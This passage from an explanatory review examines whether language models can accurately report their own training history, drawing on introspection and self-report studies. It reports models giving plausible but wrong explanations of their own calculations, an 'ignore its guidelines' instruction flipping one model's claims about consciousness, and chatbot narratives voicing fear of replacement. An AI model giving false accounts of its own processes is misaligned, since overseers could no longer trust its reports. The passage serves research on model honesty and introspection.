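Revision still helped every model on balance. In traces with both a first and a final answer, final answers were more accurate by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. Nearly all of its corrections came with an "aha" that improved the state, but this is partly true by definition, because switching to the right answer raises the quality score by a third of a point.

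The labels are uncertain because two language models that Guo and colleagues compared as annotators agreed only moderately on individual events. The visible traces also varied in length, from about 100 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19,000 for Kimi K3. A hundred characters is roughly one sentence, which is too short to show how a model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that visible text can't be used to establish whether an "aha" moment occurs inside a model, and that one could occur without appearing in the text.

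They also tested whether earlier reasoning makes a model keep a wrong answer. In traces where a model had detected a conflict while favouring a wrong answer, they deleted its previous reasoning but kept the puzzle and a standard description of the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept the wrong answer in 25% of 60 cases instead of 57%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9% of 44 cases instead of 48%. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer, partly by making the models keep their mistakes. But most of the answers they switched to were also wrong. The number of right answers rose only from 6 to 11 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 5 to 7 for Qwen 3.8 Max, and deleting the reasoning led to more errors on puzzles where the favoured answer had been right.

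## Can a model report that its own training reorganised it?

When a language model writes an answer, its input includes its reasoning trace but not its training history. If someone asks it whether it had a sudden insight during training, it has to answer a question about earlier sets of weights with the weights it has now.

### What such a report could draw on

Developers may keep earlier checkpoints and a log of the loss, but a deployed model has no access to them unless someone puts them in its prompt or its training text. Without such text, the model could report a reorganisation accurately only if its final weights contained some trace of it.

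A network's final weights can be a poor record of how it was trained. In the two-weight network, starting with smaller weights lengthens the plateau, but if the weights start equal, both end at 1 either way, so the plateau's length can't be worked out from the final weights. If they start unequal, the difference between their squares stays fixed throughout training, which preserves a little information about the start. A large model may keep more traces of its training, but to report them it would also need to put them into words, and ordinary training doesn't correct a model's mistakes about its own history.

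A model could more easily draw such a report from its training text. For recent models, that text probably includes articles about grokking as well as human stories of insight, so even a technically plausible account of an "aha" moment needn't reflect the model's own history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more general version of this difficulty, known as the gaming problem, in which training data contain so many signs of mental life that those signs are no longer reliable evidence of it when a model produces them.

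Researchers can sometimes trace a model's self-descriptions to their source. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) did this for statements about consciousness in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. She gave the same forty test items to models at 66 pretraining checkpoints and after each released stage of post-training, and counted relevant phrases in the training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's pretraining text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, but at least 2,400 times per billion in OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues.

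The finished OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When the question included an instruction to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries. The models tested are small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and the questions weren't about reorganisation. But the results show how much a model's first-person statements can depend on the wording of the question. The same kind of count could show how often claims of insight appear in a model's training dialogues.

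### Models that describe behaviour they have learned

Some self-reports do carry information. In January 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors reported that fine-tuned models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples that did not describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same three tasks with open models. One model learned to choose risky gambles over smaller, certain rewards, another learned to write insecure code, and others learned a game in which the player tries to make someone else say a secret word.

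The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and measured how often the answers matched the training:

| Learned behaviour | One rank-1 adapter in one layer | Adapters throughout the model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 68% |

These success rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute comes from a test in which Bozoukov and colleagues gave a model an internal pattern from the wrong task, such as the risk pattern before questions about code. The model then gave the self-aware answer 10% to 22% of the time.

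The rates for the right task are well above that, but self-knowledge is only one possible explanation. If an adapter makes the word "risk" more likely in any context, the model will also answer "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. That answer would be correct and useful to a developer, but it wouldn't come from introspection.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out this kind of shortcut by putting a known state into a model. To get the activity pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's internal activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activity at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it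 was about.

The yes-or-no part of the question matters because a planted concept could make a model output "dust" even if the model hadn't detected anything unusual. To answer "yes" first, it has to detect something unusual. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model coherently reported a thought and then named it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some unreleased variants and models without post-training gave many. Injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so the patterns don't simply push the model towards agreeing.

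The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of injections. If it reports a thought, the probability of an injection rises from 50% to at least 87%, because 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03) = 0.87. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 44%, so silence is much weaker evidence than a report.

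The conditions are unusually favourable, however. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. He also warns that the models may have invented much of the detail in their reports, such as how a thought "felt". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that models can notice an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept.

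Macar and co-authors again found modest detection rates and no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on open models. The ability emerged during post-training. So the result extends beyond Anthropic's models, but it depends on how developers train a model to answer.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model something closer to a question about its past. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was a mistake, but if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, it answered that the word was intended.

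This suggests that a model can access its earlier activity within a conversation, because attention keeps information about earlier tokens available. Training leaves no comparable record of earlier checkpoints. The experiment also shows how a report about the past can be wrong, since the researcher had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, examines which internal patterns a model can report. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's activity that, on average over many contexts, makes the token more likely to appear now or later in the text. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It chose soccer, but when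 the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

The researchers split each concept's full pattern into a part that a few of these directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

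A model can use information without reporting it correctly. In one example, researchers swapped a model's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Its ability to continue in Spanish therefore did not depend on the direction that controlled its report.

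The report also depends on which concepts are active, whatever activated them. When the researchers made a model begin its answer by claiming to have detected an injected thought, the thought it was most likely to name was "elephant", a word that was already prominent in the lens while the model was reading the question. A question about sudden insight could similarly activate the concept of insight and lead the model to report one, whatever had happened in training.

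### Explanations that don't match the computation

Models also give wrong accounts of calculations they have just done. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, they gave 95.

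When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This schoolbook method gives the right answer, but the tracing had found that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic through weight changes that improve its predictions. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the calculation.

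This is one example from one model, released in 2024. The researchers did their tracing on a simplified substitute for the model, though they checked their general approach by intervening on the original. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the example shows that a confident, coherent and mathematically valid explanation can be wrong about how a model reached its answer.

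People may also explain their own behaviour without observing its causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants in experiments sometimes didn't know that something had influenced their response, or even that they had responded. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses with theories about what would plausibly cause them. These theories are often right, so an accurate explanation doesn't prove that the person observed the cause.

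Psychologists have disputed how far this pessimism should go. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's argument with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no research programme was continuing its experiments. People in the dot experiment were fairly good at reporting whether they had used colour, but they had done the task minutes earlier and could remember some of it.

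### Why knowing a tendency doesn't reveal its history

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and grounded. A grounded report would change if the thing it describes were different. A model's description of itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but the model may be repeating its training data. A report about training history is grounded if a different history would have led to a different report, even if the model had ended up with the same abilities.

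Experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues show how reports can fail this condition. In one question, they tell the model that researchers have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a certain way, and ask which way. A fine-tuned model can answer correctly from its present preference for risk. But Bozoukov and colleagues also produced the same preference without changing any weights, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity. On the questions about risk, both versions gave the self-aware answer every time, though only one had been fine-tuned.

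A model that can report that it has changed may still be unable to report how fast. A preference for risk, for example, could have appeared within five training steps or grown over five hundred. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the same method of modular addition whether or not generalisation was delayed, so even a network that could describe its method perfectly would not reveal by doing so whether it had grokked.

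Better introspection would not necessarily solve this. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a proposal to train models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers. If developers trained a model on the correct account of its own history, it would learn to repeat that account, which would be accurate because the developers had kept records. To show that the model could read its history from its weights, they would have to ask about changes that the training answers left out.

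### Published accounts of being changed by training

A limited search found no published case of a model reporting that its internal representations had suddenly reorganised during training. It also found no experiment that checked such a report against checkpoints or training logs, though either may exist.

The closest accounts come from *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers addressed chatbots as therapy clients and asked them standard questions about their past, relationships and fears. Grok described its early fine-tuning as "a crossroads" that had left it hesitant. Gemini wrote that a public error about the James Webb telescope "fundamentally changed my personality". Claude declined to take the role of client.

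Gemini's story is unlikely to be a memory. The error appears to be one that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made in a 2023 advertisement. The press covered it widely, so a later model could easily have learned about it from its training text.

Khadangi and colleagues tested how stable the stories were by counting themes such as punishment, constraint and fear of replacement across 525 sessions. Asking each question in a fresh conversation barely changed the total number of themes (0.13 standard deviations, which chance could explain). The emotional tone was much less stable. On a standard anxiety questionnaire, the models' answers reached the range for moderate or severe anxiety in humans in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and in none with a neutral one.

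A story that a model repeats in new conversations must have some lasting source, but that source could be the fine-tuning data rather than the events in the story. Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that the models suffer or have autobiographical memories. To find out whether the stories are true, someone would have to compare them with the developers' records.

### A test with matched models

The most direct test would compare models whose closely spaced checkpoints show a sudden internal reorganisation with models that have the same final abilities but in which researchers prevented the reorganisation or spread it out. Chen and colleagues did something like this when they suppressed attention to grammar and the sharp change disappeared. Their models couldn't answer questions, though, and the two versions ended with different grammar scores, so the test would need a gentler intervention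 on models that can hold a conversation.

Both groups would need the same training text, with no description of the experiment in it. An interviewer who didn't know which group each model belonged to would then ask them all the same questions. The key measure would be how much more often the first group reports an insight than the second.

With invented figures, suppose 60% of the models that reorganised report an insight, and so do 55% of those that didn't. If a model is equally likely to come from either group, then after a report:

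probability of a reorganisation = (0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50) = 0.52

The report has moved the probability from 50% to 52%, although most models that reorganised gave the right answer. Lower false-alarm rates would make the same 60% far more informative:

| Reports after a reorganisation | Reports without one | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 10% |
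|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 52% | 11% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 18% |
| 60% | 6% | 91% | 53% |

Researchers would also need many models to detect a small difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 55%, they would need about 1,500 separately trained models in each group, compared with about 40 per group for a gap between 60% and 30%. They could not use 1,500 answers from one model instead, because all of those answers would come from the same training history.

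More specific questions would make guessing harder. The interviewer could name two skills, only one of which appeared suddenly, and ask the model which one it was. In a group of models, the first skill should be the sudden one for half and the second for the other half, so that general knowledge about training doesn't help. The interviewer should also ask a different model the same question about each model. If the second model does just as well, the first model's answers don't show that it has special access to its own past.

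If the groups did answer differently, researchers could fine-tune some models from each group on documents describing a false training history. If the models' reports then matched the documents, the original difference might still be real, but nobody could rely on a deployed model's account without knowing what its developers had told it.
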